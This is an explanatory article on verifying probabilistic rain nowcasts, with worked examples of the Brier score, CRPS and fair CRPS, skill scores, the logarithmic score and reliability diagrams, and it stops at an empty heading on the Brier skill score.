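# Testing probabilistic rain nowcasts: calibration, CRPS, reliability diagrams and ensemble spread

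## What a probabilistic rain nowcast is, and what calibration means

A nowcast is a detailed local weather forecast for the next few minutes to hours, based mostly on recent radar or satellite images. Keith Browning first defined the term in 1981. In 2010 a working group of the World Meteorological Organization settled on a range from the present to six hours ahead (Schmid, Wang and Harou, *Nowcasting Guidelines*, 2019). Rain nowcasts often stop sooner, at 90 minutes or two hours. Flood-warning services, air traffic controllers and emergency services use them.

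A probabilistic nowcast gives chances instead of one amount. For example, it might give a 30% chance that rain over a certain square kilometre will exceed 1 mm/h at 15:40. One observation can't show whether the 30% was right, because the rain either exceeds 1 mm/h or it doesn't. Testing such probabilities takes many forecasts and a scoring method that gives forecasters no reason to misreport what they believe.

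### What radar measures, and why an hour is a long time

A weather radar sends out pulses of microwaves and measures how strongly raindrops, snow and hail scatter them back. Meteorologists estimate the rain rate from the strength of this echo, called reflectivity, which they express on a logarithmic scale in dBZ. Radar suits nowcasting because it covers a large area in three dimensions and updates every few minutes. Schmid and colleagues note that it resolves rain to less than a kilometre within about 60 km of the instrument.

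Every five minutes, the UK Met Office combines data from more than 15 radars into a map of 1,536 by 1,280 grid cells, each a kilometre across. It corrects the map for the effect of hills and adjusts it with rain gauge measurements. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, trained and tested a neural network called DGMR on these maps. The "observations" they scored forecasts against were therefore radar estimates.

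The simplest way to forecast from such maps is extrapolation. A program compares the latest images in tiles, typically 20 to 40 km wide, and finds how far the rain in each tile has moved. It interpolates these movements to every pixel and shifts the rain field forward. The method assumes that the rain changes little as it moves, which is reasonable for a broad, steady band but poor for showers. Showers are convective, meaning they form where warm, moist air rises. New ones can appear where there was no echo, and others merge or die out within the forecast period.

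*MambaRain* (2026), a paper on forecasts up to three hours ahead, says these changes increasingly dominate after 30 to 60 minutes. It attributes this to chaos, since small differences in the stability of the air or the inflow of moisture quickly grow into different weather. Radar images alone carry limited information about those differences, and *Do Echo Top Heights Improve Deep Learning Nowcasts?* (2025) concludes that nobody can yet reliably predict the growth and decay of rain cells from these images. Physical simulations of the atmosphere represent both processes, but they need time to settle after they start. Ravuri and colleagues point out that this takes longer than the two hours a nowcast is meant to cover.

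### Distributions, ensembles and members

At 15:00 there are several plausible rain maps for 16:00, and a forecaster can try to describe all of them. A forecast's predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible rain amount. Most systems represent this distribution with an ensemble, a set of sampled forecasts called members, rather than with a formula. In conventional weather forecasting, the members come from running a simulation several times from slightly different starting states. Nowcasting systems more often add random noise to an extrapolation or draw repeatedly from a neural network that generates rain fields.

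An ensemble gives the probability of an event as the fraction of its members in which the event occurs. If 6 of 20 members have more than 1 mm/h in a cell, the forecast probability of exceeding 1 mm/h there is 30%. Each member is a complete map, so the ensemble also shows which cells are likely to be wet together.

According to *MW-Nowcast* (2026), if a network that issues a single map is trained with a penalty on point-by-point errors, it tends to average over the plausible futures, and intense rain fades from the forecast as lead time increases. Lead time is the gap between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for.

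An ensemble does not guarantee correct percentages. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) describes a system that beat a leading competitor on 18 of 24 metrics over four radar datasets. But the typical spread of its members was about 0.43 times the typical error of their mean, and in a calibrated ensemble that ratio would be near 1. Meteorologists call such an ensemble underdispersed, meaning that its members are too close together and the observed outcome falls outside their range too often. Anyone who took its percentages at face value would be overconfident, and the paper recommends correcting the spread separately before most probabilistic uses.

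### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other stated chance. A reliability diagram shows this for one event, such as rain above 1 mm/h, by plotting observed frequency against stated chance. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) use an equivalent idea for whole distributions, calling a forecast calibrated if the observation can't be told apart from a random draw from the predictive distribution. For an ensemble, this means the observed rain should be indistinguishable from another member.

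Calibration, which many meteorologists call reliability, is necessary for a good forecast but far from sufficient. Suppose it rains on 3 days in 10 somewhere, and a forecaster ignores current conditions and states a 30% chance every day. Over a long enough period, it rains after 30% of those forecasts, so they are calibrated, but they are useless for deciding which day to hold a picnic. Always forecasting the long-run frequency is called climatology, and it is the usual baseline against which other forecasts are compared.

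Climatology lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it is easy to achieve and worthless by itself. A forecaster who always predicts 4 mm/h with certainty is as sharp as possible but nearly always wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

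A simulation of 10,000 forecasts illustrates this. In each round the computer draws a number $\mu$, which stands for everything one could know about the present state of the atmosphere, and then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on $\mu$ with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues that curve. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues the same curve every time, centred on zero with variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% of rounds and the climatological forecaster's in 90.7%, so by this check they are equally good. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65.

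Another forecaster in the same simulation is more worrying because his failing is harder to spot. He assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have the right centre but too much spread. Every forecast is wrong, yet the pooled 90% intervals contained the outcome 89.5% of the time because errors of opposite sign cancelled. Forecasts can therefore look well calibrated over a whole test set even if they are bad in each kind of weather within it.

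### The Brier score, and why it is proper

When one forecaster is better calibrated and another is sharper, a scoring rule can rank them by giving each forecast a single penalty once the outcome is known. But forecasters may hedge to improve their scores, stating something other than what they think will occur. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed a score that removes the incentive to hedge.

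In its modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier summed over both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every value; the figures below are halved to match current usage.) Suppose the true chance of rain is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. With probability $q$ it rains and the penalty is $(1-p)^2$; otherwise it is $p^2$. The expected score is

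$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right depends only on the weather, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first is the penalty for stating a probability other than the true one, and it is zero only when $p = q$. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper.

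In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten forecast occasions. Stating 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, and stating 0.2 every time 0.22. The difference of 0.01 equals $(0.2-0.3)^2$, which matches the formula. The forecaster's actual statements, which varied from case to case, scored about 0.095. Ten cases are weak evidence of skill, but they show that a forecaster can get a lower (better) score by telling wet occasions from dry ones, which climatology can't do.

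If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, rather than the squared difference, the expected penalty is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q)$, where $q$ is the true chance of rain. This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is zero when rain is less likely than not and one when it is more likely than not. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses this as its first example of an improper rule. For a true chance of 0.3, the two rules compare as follows.

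| Stated chance | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under absolute error the honest forecaster does worse than a colleague who declares that rain is impossible.

Scores for whole distributions can also be improper. One published criterion adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean, apparently to reward both accuracy and sharpness. Brehmer and Gneiting show that a forecaster gets the best expected score under this criterion by stating the right mean and no uncertainty. If the squared error is instead divided by the variance, a forecaster can always lower the expected penalty by claiming more uncertainty. Scoring an ensemble by an ad hoc combination of error and spread can therefore lead its designers to give it too little or too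 much spread.

The standard proper score for a rain amount is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over all possible thresholds. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, it separated the forecasters that the interval check could not. The ideal forecaster averaged 0.56, the one with the three students 0.61, and the climatological one 0.78.

### Most of the map is dry

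Rain is hard to forecast and score, mainly because it usually isn't raining. In a sample of full UK radar maps from 2019, Ravuri and colleagues found no rain in 89.18% of grid cells. Another 7.68% had some rain but no more than 1 mm/h, and 2.75% had between 1 and 4 mm/h. Only 0.03% had very heavy rain, above 10 mm/h. In their US sample, more of the map was dry (94.52%), but very heavy rain was more common (0.08%).

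A predictive distribution for one cell therefore tends to have a large probability at zero and a long, thin tail of heavier amounts. A bell curve fits this shape badly and would assign some probability to negative rain. The zeros also complicate the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls at each position among the sorted ensemble members, because a dry observation ties with every dry member.

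Averages over so many dry cells are easy to misread. In the UK sample, rain exceeded 1 mm/h in about 3.1% of cells. A forecaster who gave this event a zero chance everywhere would have a Brier score of about 0.031, and one who gave it a 3.1% chance everywhere would score about 0.030. Both scores look excellent beside the 0.21 of Brier's example, though neither forecast shows where the rain is. A Brier score for rain therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of climatology for the same event and cells. Absolute error is even less suitable here, because changing the forecast from the observed frequency of 3.1% to zero would roughly halve the expected penalty, from 0.061 to 0.031, which would reward forecasters for never forecasting rain.

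One common response is to leave correct dry forecasts out of the score. For rain above a chosen threshold, the critical success index (CSI) is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. If 100 cells exceed the threshold and a forecast marks 120, of which 60 are right, there are 60 hits, 40 misses and 60 false alarms, so the CSI is 60/160, or 0.375. A higher CSI is better. The forecaster who never predicts rain above 1 mm/h is right in almost 97% of cells but has a CSI of zero.

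But CSI scores only yes/no forecasts, so using it on a probabilistic nowcast requires first converting each chance to a yes or a no, for example by counting anything above 50% as a yes. With that threshold, chances of 5% and 40% both become a no, and CSI can't show which of them matched how often it rained.

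## One grid cell scored by hand: CRPS and the error of the mean

Suppose the five members of a nowcast issued at 15:00 give 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6 mm/h for one grid cell at 16:00. If each member counts equally, the predictive distribution has a 60% chance of no rain, a 20% chance of 4 mm/h and a 20% chance of 6 mm/h. Its median is zero and its mean is 2 mm/h.

### Two ways to calculate CRPS

CRPS extends the Brier score from one event to every rain amount. For each threshold $u$, let $p(u)$ be the stated chance of more than $u$ mm/h, and let $o(u)$ be 1 if the observed rain exceeds $u$ and 0 if it doesn't. CRPS adds up the squared differences:

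$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^\infty \big(p(u) - o(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

In this cell, the forecast chance of exceeding any threshold from 0 to 4 mm/h is 40%. From 4 to 6 mm/h it is 20%, and above that it is zero. If no rain falls, $o(u)$ is zero at every threshold, so the CRPS is $0.4^2 \times 4 + 0.2^2 \times 2 = 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72$ mm/h.

The other form needs no thresholds. If $y$ is the observed amount, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution, then

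$$\text{CRPS} = \text{mean}\,|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}\,|X - X'|.$$

With no rain observed, the members' average distance from the observation is $(0+0+0+4+6)/5 = 2$. The second term uses the differences between all 25 ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Six pairs differ by 4, six by 6 and two by 2, and the rest are equal. The differences sum to 64, so their mean is 2.56 and half of that is 1.28. The score is again $2 - 1.28 = 0.72$.

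The forms agree because they agree at each threshold $u$. Each member is coded as 1 if it exceeds $u$ and 0 otherwise, so $p(u)$ is the average code. The codes' mean squared distance from $o(u)$ equals $(p(u)-o(u))^2$ plus their variance, which is half the mean squared difference between pairs of codes. So $(p(u)-o(u))^2$ equals the mean squared distance minus half the mean squared difference between pairs. Two rain amounts have different codes only at thresholds between them, so integrating the squared difference between their codes over all thresholds gives the distance between the amounts in mm/h.

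James Matheson and Robert Winkler published the score in 1976, though Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* also credits a 1974 work by Brown. Applications followed slowly because few distributions had a ready formula for the integral. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) promoted the second form, which anyone can estimate from random draws.

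### The mean is an amount that never occurs

A forecast of a single amount $x$ gives a 100% chance of exceeding every threshold below $x$ and no chance of exceeding any above it. It differs from the outcome $y$ only at thresholds between $x$ and $y$, where the squared difference is 1, so its CRPS is the absolute error $|x-y|$. We can therefore use CRPS to compare the five-member distribution directly with its own median or mean.

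Suppose that rain in the cell really does follow the stated distribution over many such occasions.

| Observed rain | How often | CRPS of the distribution | Error of the median (0) | Error of the mean (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm/h | 60% | 0.72 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 mm/h | 20% | 1.52 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 mm/h | 20% | 2.72 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | | 1.28 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The median scores better than the distribution on every dry occasion, and most occasions are dry, but it scores much worse when it rains. The mean has the worst average score. The mean forecast is 2 mm/h, an amount that never falls in this cell.

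Even the correct distribution scores 1.28 instead of zero, since nobody can tell in advance which occasions will be wet. If $q(u)$ is the true chance of exceeding $u$, the expected CRPS of any forecast is

$$\int (p-q)^2\,du + \int q(1-q)\,du.$$

This is the formula for the expected Brier score, integrated over thresholds. The second integral is 1.28 for any forecast. The first is zero if the forecast is the correct distribution, 0.72 if it is only the median and 1.12 if it is only the mean.

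Squared error reverses the ranking of the two single forecasts, averaging 6.4 for the mean and 10.4 for the median. For any single forecast $a$, the expected squared error is the variance of the rain plus the squared distance from $a$ to the mean, so the mean always minimises it. The median, here zero, minimises expected absolute error. Raising the forecast slightly above zero increases the absolute error on the 60% of occasions that are dry and reduces it by the same amount on the other 40%. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore pair squared error with the mean of a predictive distribution and absolute error with its median. A modeller who trains a network on squared error and then reports its absolute error is testing it on a task it wasn't trained for.

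Squared error of the mean is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, because it depends only on the forecast's mean. The five members, a 100% chance of 2 mm/h, and an 80% chance of no rain with a 20% chance of 10 mm/h all get the same score, since each forecast has a mean of 2 mm/h.

*MW-Nowcast* uses a partial remedy, the probability-matched mean, wherever it needs a single map. The method ranks the grid cells by their ensemble mean, pools all the members' values, and replaces the means with amounts taken from the pool in the same order. The cell with the highest mean therefore gets one of the highest amounts that any member produced anywhere. This restores realistic heavy rain to the map, but the map still gives only one amount per cell, without the probability of any other amount.

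### A 3 mm/h alarm

Suppose a site manager wants to protect some equipment if rain will exceed 3 mm/h. The ensemble mean is 2 mm/h, so a manager who sees only the mean does nothing. But two of the five members are above the threshold, so the ensemble gives a 40% chance of exceeding it. The manager also couldn't use the mean to distinguish this forecast from the other two, which have the same mean but give chances of 0% and 20%.

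Whether 40% is enough depends on the cost of protection, $C$, and the loss it would prevent, $L$. Acting costs $C$ whether or not the rain comes. Not acting costs $L$ with probability $p$, or $pL$ on average. It is therefore cheaper to act when $pL > C$, meaning when the probability exceeds $C/L$. If covering the equipment costs £200 and prevents £1,000 of damage, the ratio is 0.2, and the manager should act: the alternative is an expected loss of £400. If covering it costs £600, the ratio is 0.6 and the manager should take the risk. A single yes/no alarm can't serve both managers. (The rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss and that the manager cares only about average expense.)

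The rule also shows what the Brier score measures. Suppose users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each user has a possible loss of 1, and all of them act on the same stated chance $p$. If the rain doesn't come, everyone with a ratio $c$ below $p$ has spent $c$ on protection needlessly, which averages $p^2/2$ over all users. If it does come, everyone with a ratio above $p$ has lost $1-c$ more than necessary, which averages $(1-p)^2/2$. Both are half the Brier score. CRPS is therefore twice the users' average avoidable expense, added up over all alarm thresholds. However, it scores one cell at a time and carries no information about whether neighbouring cells get wet together.

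*MW-Nowcast* uses the cost-loss rule to calculate relative economic value. Relative economic value is the saving a forecast brings over the better of two fixed policies, always acting and never acting, as a fraction of the saving from a perfect forecast. In the US tests, at four and six hours ahead, the system had positive value over a broad range of cost-loss ratios for rain above 16 and 32 mm/h, while its competitors' values were close to zero. But the calculation uses the probability threshold that works best on the test data for each ratio. If rain followed only 20% of the forecasts that gave it a 40% chance, a user with a ratio of 0.3 who took the 40% literally would act too often. The calculation would use a higher threshold for that user, so relative economic value measures what a forecast is worth to someone who already knows how to correct its percentages.

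### Why small ensembles score worse

So far we have treated the five members as the whole distribution. A real system's members are usually random draws from a distribution we can't observe directly, and a few draws represent it only roughly.

The usual estimate of CRPS from $M$ members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_k |x_k - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_k\sum_l |x_k - x_l|.$$

The first term is right on average. The second is too small, because $M$ of the $M^2$ pairs compare a member with itself and contribute nothing. On average it comes to only $(1 - 1/M)$ times its proper value. Since the formula subtracts this term, the expected score is too high by

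$$\frac{E|X-X'|}{2M},$$

where $E|X-X'|$ is the average difference between two independent members. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived this penalty. For a perfect forecast, whose expected CRPS is $\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$, it multiplies the score by $(M+1)/M$. In the example cell, a perfect system would average 1.28 with unlimited members, 1.34 with 20 and 1.60 with four. A single random member would average 2.56, twice the score of the distribution it came from, and worse than the mean.

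A system with 20 members can therefore beat a better system with four. Giving both the same number of members doesn't fully fix this, because the penalty is proportional to spread and developers can reduce it by making the members too similar. Suppose the outcome comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the members come from one with the right centre and standard deviation $s$. Their expected score is proportional to $\sqrt{2(1+s^2)} - (1-1/M)s$, which is always lowest at an $s$ below 1.

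| Members | Penalty on a perfect ensemble | Spread with the best expected score (true spread = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 83% |
| 20 | 5% | 91% |
| 50 | 2% | 96% |

With four members, an ensemble that is a third too narrow scores about 4% better than a calibrated one. The gain is small, but it favours the error that nowcasting ensembles already tend to make. *MW-Nowcast* used the usual CRPS estimate with four members for each ensemble system it compared.

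Ferro gives an even simpler case, in which an event has a one-in-four chance and the ensemble has one member that either forecasts the event or doesn't. If the member is drawn at random with the same one-in-four chance of forecasting the event, its expected Brier score is 3/8, compared with 1/4 for a member that never forecasts it.

### Fair CRPS, and what the members stand for

The fair CRPS removes the penalty by dividing the sum over pairs by $M(M-1)$ instead of $M^2$, which leaves out the comparisons of members with themselves:

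$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_k |x_k - y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_k\sum_l |x_k - x_l|.$$

Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members and the observation come from the same distribution. With the fair version of the CRPS, the pair term for the five members and a dry hour rises from 1.28 to $64/40 = 1.6$, and the score falls from 0.72 to 0.40.

Whether 0.72 or 0.40 is the right score depends on how the members were chosen. If a forecaster chose them to represent a 60/20/20 distribution, 0.72 is the score of that distribution. Choosing members carefully improves the usual CRPS. Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the best places for five members are the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, which in this distribution are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6. If the members are five random draws, the fair score of 0.40 is an unbiased estimate of the score of the distribution they came from.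 The fair score is meaningful mainly as an average over many cases. With two members at 0 and 6 mm/h, for example, a single fair score is zero for any observation between them.

Researchers disagree about which version to report. The scoringrules software library uses the usual one by default, scoring the members themselves. Its documentation, *Ensemble forecasts*, explains that people making decisions have only those members to go on. The site manager with the 3 mm/h alarm is in this position, and if four members give a rough percentage, the roughness is a real defect in the forecast. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a neural network for global forecasts days ahead, also uses the usual version, because its comparison included existing ensembles from physical simulations and its developers did not want to assume that anyone could enlarge those at will.

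*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026), by contrast, calls the fair version necessary for comparing products with different numbers of members. The fair version seems the better choice for comparing models, since a developer can usually draw more members from a generative network later but can't as easily fix a bad distribution. The usual score suits a service that will issue exactly the ensemble under test. As an intermediate option, Ferro and colleagues estimate the score at any chosen ensemble size. For a four-member system, subtracting a tenth of the average difference between its members from the usual CRPS estimates what the score would be with 20 members. In the example cell, this lowers the score from 1.60 to 1.34.

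The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws, given the observations the forecast started from. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, examined corrections that adjust each member using the mean of all of them. These corrections make the members depend on each other, and the fair CRPS then rewards too much spread. When a four-member ensemble is already reliable and the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variance, Roberts's formula shows that the correction with the best expected fair CRPS stretches the members' departures from their mean by 79%. With 20 members, the stretch is 11%. The members of *MW-Nowcast* don't have this problem because the radar history determines the one deterministic forecast they share, and the random part of each member is separate.

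The fair CRPS is undefined for a single forecast because its pair term becomes zero divided by zero. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* drops that term for single forecasts and uses the absolute error. This is reasonable for a forecaster who deliberately issues one amount. Scoring one random ensemble member this way and concluding that the system that produced it is twice as bad would be misleading.

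### Skill relative to a reference

A CRPS of 1.28 mm/h means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the weather was to predict. The CRPS skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast on the same cases:

$$\text{CRPSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{CRPS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{CRPS}_{\text{reference}}}.$$

The skill score is 1 for a forecast that is certain and right every time, 0 for one as good as the reference, and negative for a worse one.

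Skill depends heavily on the reference forecast. *MW-Nowcast* uses persistence, which holds the latest radar map constant. If it is raining at 4 mm/h in the example cell at 15:00, persistence has an expected error of 2.8, so the correct distribution has a skill of $1 - 1.28/2.8 = 0.54$. Suppose that climatology for the cell is a 90% chance of no rain and a 10% chance of 4 mm/h. Its expected CRPS on these occasions is 1.72, so the correct distribution has a skill of only 0.26 against it. Persistence is easier to beat here partly because it forecasts a single amount and so gets no credit for representing uncertainty.

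Ensemble size also affects this comparison. Climatology is in effect an ensemble with unlimited members, so a four-member forecast with some skill can get a negative skill score against it under the usual CRPS. Ferro and colleagues suggest using a reference ensemble of the same size as the forecast, drawn at random from climatology.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Hedging can therefore improve the expected skill score, although for the Brier skill score the benefit becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is safer to rank systems by their average CRPS on the same cases and use the skill score to express the size of the difference.

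### The case for the logarithmic score

The main alternative to CRPS is the logarithmic score, also called ignorance, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of the observed outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and an advantage of one bit means giving the outcome twice the probability, on average. In the example cell, a dry hour scores $-\log_2 0.6 = 0.74$ bits and 4 mm/h scores 2.32. For amounts on a continuous scale, the probability density at the observed amount replaces the probability.

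Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that every evaluation should include the logarithmic score. This score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, and it is essentially the only proper score for continuous amounts with this property. CRPS also depends on how the forecaster distributed the rest of the probability, which Du shows can produce odd results.

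In a version of Du's main example adapted to rain, forecaster A expects either 1–3 or 5–7 mm/h, with equal chances and nothing in between. Forecaster B expects either 3–5 or 7–9 mm/h, also with equal chances. The observed rain is 4 mm/h, which only A had ruled out. Yet A gets the better (lower) CRPS, 0.83 against B's 1.08, because CRPS is lowest when the observation falls at the median of the forecast, however little probability lies there. This ranking is defensible, since all of A's amounts were within 3 mm/h of the observed rain, while half of B's probability was further away. A more serious consequence, according to Du, is that if a modeller can only shift a two-humped forecast up or down, and the outcome is always close to one value, tuning by CRPS will put that value in the gap between the humps.

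Du also objects that CRPS depends on the unit. One wind speed forecast can score better than another in metres per second but worse after both are converted to wind power, although the conversion doesn't change the information in either. Rain forecasts can be scored in mm/h or dBZ. Under the conversion in *MW-Nowcast*, each tenfold increase in rain rate adds 14 dBZ. The step from 1 to 2 mm/h counts the same as the step from 10 to 11 mm/h when CRPS is calculated in mm/h, but about seven times as much when it is calculated in dBZ. Papers that report CRPS in different units therefore give different relative weight to light and heavy rain. Changing the unit does not affect differences in the logarithmic score between forecasts.

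CRPS and the logarithmic score also treat overconfidence differently. Suppose the truth is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and two forecasts have the right centre but standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The narrow forecast has the better expected CRPS, 8% above the ideal against 16% for the wide one. By the logarithmic score, the wide forecast is better by about 0.7 bits. CRPS therefore penalises underdispersed nowcasts less than the logarithmic score does. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) also warns that CRPS can be lenient towards extreme mispredictions.

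If 5 mm/h falls in the example cell, the logarithmic score is infinite because no member has that amount, even though two members were only 1 mm/h away. The CRPS is 2.12. Gneiting and Raftery consider it desirable to give credit for such near misses, especially when a distribution has several peaks. Avoiding infinite logarithmic scores requires smoothing the members into a continuous curve, so the score then tests the smoothing as well as the ensemble. Smoothing is harder for rain because so much of the probability is at exactly zero, where an ordinary density doesn't exist. If the observations are rounded, a forecaster can also improve the logarithmic score by placing tall, thin spikes in the density at the values the instrument can report.

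The logarithmic score also penalises surprises so severely that a few cases can dominate the average, as *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) notes. It has an ensemble-size bias too. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) fitted bell curves to small ensembles and found that the uncorrected score favours too much spread, whereas the usual CRPS favours too little. The paper's correction works only if the members follow a bell curve, which rain does not, while the fair CRPS works for a distribution of any shape.

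Du also argues that CRPS has no direct meaning for people making decisions. The cost-loss calculation answers this well by expressing CRPS as avoidable expense. The logarithmic score has a similar interpretation for yes/no events but weights the users differently. Gneiting and Raftery give the weight as $1/(c(1-c))$ for a cost-loss ratio $c$, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.5. This weighting may suit warnings of rare, destructive rain, where protection is cheap compared with the damage. However, the score also requires accurate small probabilities, and a four-member ensemble can't give a probability between zero and 25%.

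The strongest practical evidence for the logarithmic score comes from a simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen. They compared the true distribution with four approximations of different shapes, using 1,000 cases and then a million. CRPS and the logarithmic score agreed on the ranking with a million cases, but only the logarithmic score reproduced it with 1,000. In one experiment with the smaller sample, CRPS placed the true distribution third. The logarithmic score needed no smoothing because the forecasts had known formulas, but it would need smoothing with a small rain ensemble. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores, each with a confidence interval, because differences were often not statistically significant even with a million cases.

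## A thousand stated chances of rain in a reliability diagram

An average Brier score or CRPS can rank two forecasters, but it doesn't show whether their percentages were too high, too low or merely uninformative. A reliability diagram shows this for one event at a time. Suppose that on each of 1,000 unsettled days a forecaster states the chance that rain at an airport will exceed 1 mm/h an hour later. In this example, "rain" means rain above that rate. To keep the arithmetic short, the forecaster says only 10%, 50% or 90%.

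| Stated chance | Times stated | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 50% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |

### Reading the diagram

The diagram plots the stated chance of rain on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Here, it rained on 5% of days when the stated chance was 10%, on 40% when it was 50%, and on 75% when it was 90%. All three points are below the diagonal, so the forecaster overstated the chance of rain at every level. The average stated chance was 26%, but it rained on only 19% of days.

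The gaps can mislead anyone who takes the percentages literally. Under the cost-loss rule, a manager whose protection costs 45% of the loss it would prevent acts on a stated chance of 50%. But it rained on only 40% of those days, so doing nothing would have been cheaper on average. The gap doesn't affect a manager whose protection costs 20% of the loss, because acting is right at both 40% and 50%.

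Common faults produce recognisable shapes. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Fault | Rain after a stated 20% | Rain after a stated 80% | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-forecasting | 10% | 70% | Below the diagonal |
| Under-forecasting | 30% | 90% | Above the diagonal |
| Overconfidence | 35% | 65% | Flatter than the diagonal |
| Underconfidence | 5% | 95% | Steeper than the diagonal |
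| No resolution | 50% | 50% | Horizontal |

Real curves often mix these. The airport forecaster's points rise by 70 percentage points while the stated chances rise by 80, so there is slight overconfidence on top of the over-forecasting. (A flat curve isn't always the fault of the predictive distribution, since having few members also flattens it.)

A reliability diagram usually comes with a bar chart of how often the forecaster used each stated chance, here 700, 200 and 100 times. The bar chart shows sharpness, which the points alone don't show. A forecaster who said 19% every day would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal, and a single bar. Short bars also mark points based on few forecasts. For rain nowcasts, the bar nearest zero is usually much taller than the others because most cells are dry, so a logarithmic axis helps.

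### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score contains the distances visible in the diagram. Let group $j$ consist of the $n_j$ forecasts with stated chance $p_j$, and let $o_j$ be the fraction of them that rain followed. The formula for the expected Brier score applies within the group, with $o_j$ in place of the true chance, so the group's average is

$$(p_j-o_j)^2 + o_j(1-o_j).$$

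The second term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The variance of all the outcomes together is $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, where $\bar o$ is the overall frequency of rain, or base rate. It equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around $\bar o$. Replacing the within-group variance accordingly and averaging over all $n$ forecasts gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j(p_j-o_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_j n_j(o_j-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

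The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the diagonal. A low value is good, which makes the name confusing, and recent papers call the term miscalibration. Resolution, which they call discrimination, measures how far the groups differ from the base rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event happens half the time, according to *Brier*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

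For the airport forecaster, the terms are as follows.

| Stated chance | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 × 0.05² = 0.00175 | 0.7 × 0.14² = 0.01372 |
| 50% | 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.00200 | 0.2 × 0.21² = 0.00882 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225 | 0.1 × 0.56² = 0.03136 |
| Total | 0.0060 | 0.0539 |

Uncertainty is 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.1539, so the Brier score is 0.0060 − 0.0539 + 0.1539 = 0.106. Adding the penalties directly gives the same score. They come to 35 for the 10% forecasts, 50 for the 50% forecasts and 21 for the 90% forecasts, or 106 over 1,000 days. The 90% forecasts make up a tenth of all forecasts but account for more than half of the resolution.

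### The Brier skill score

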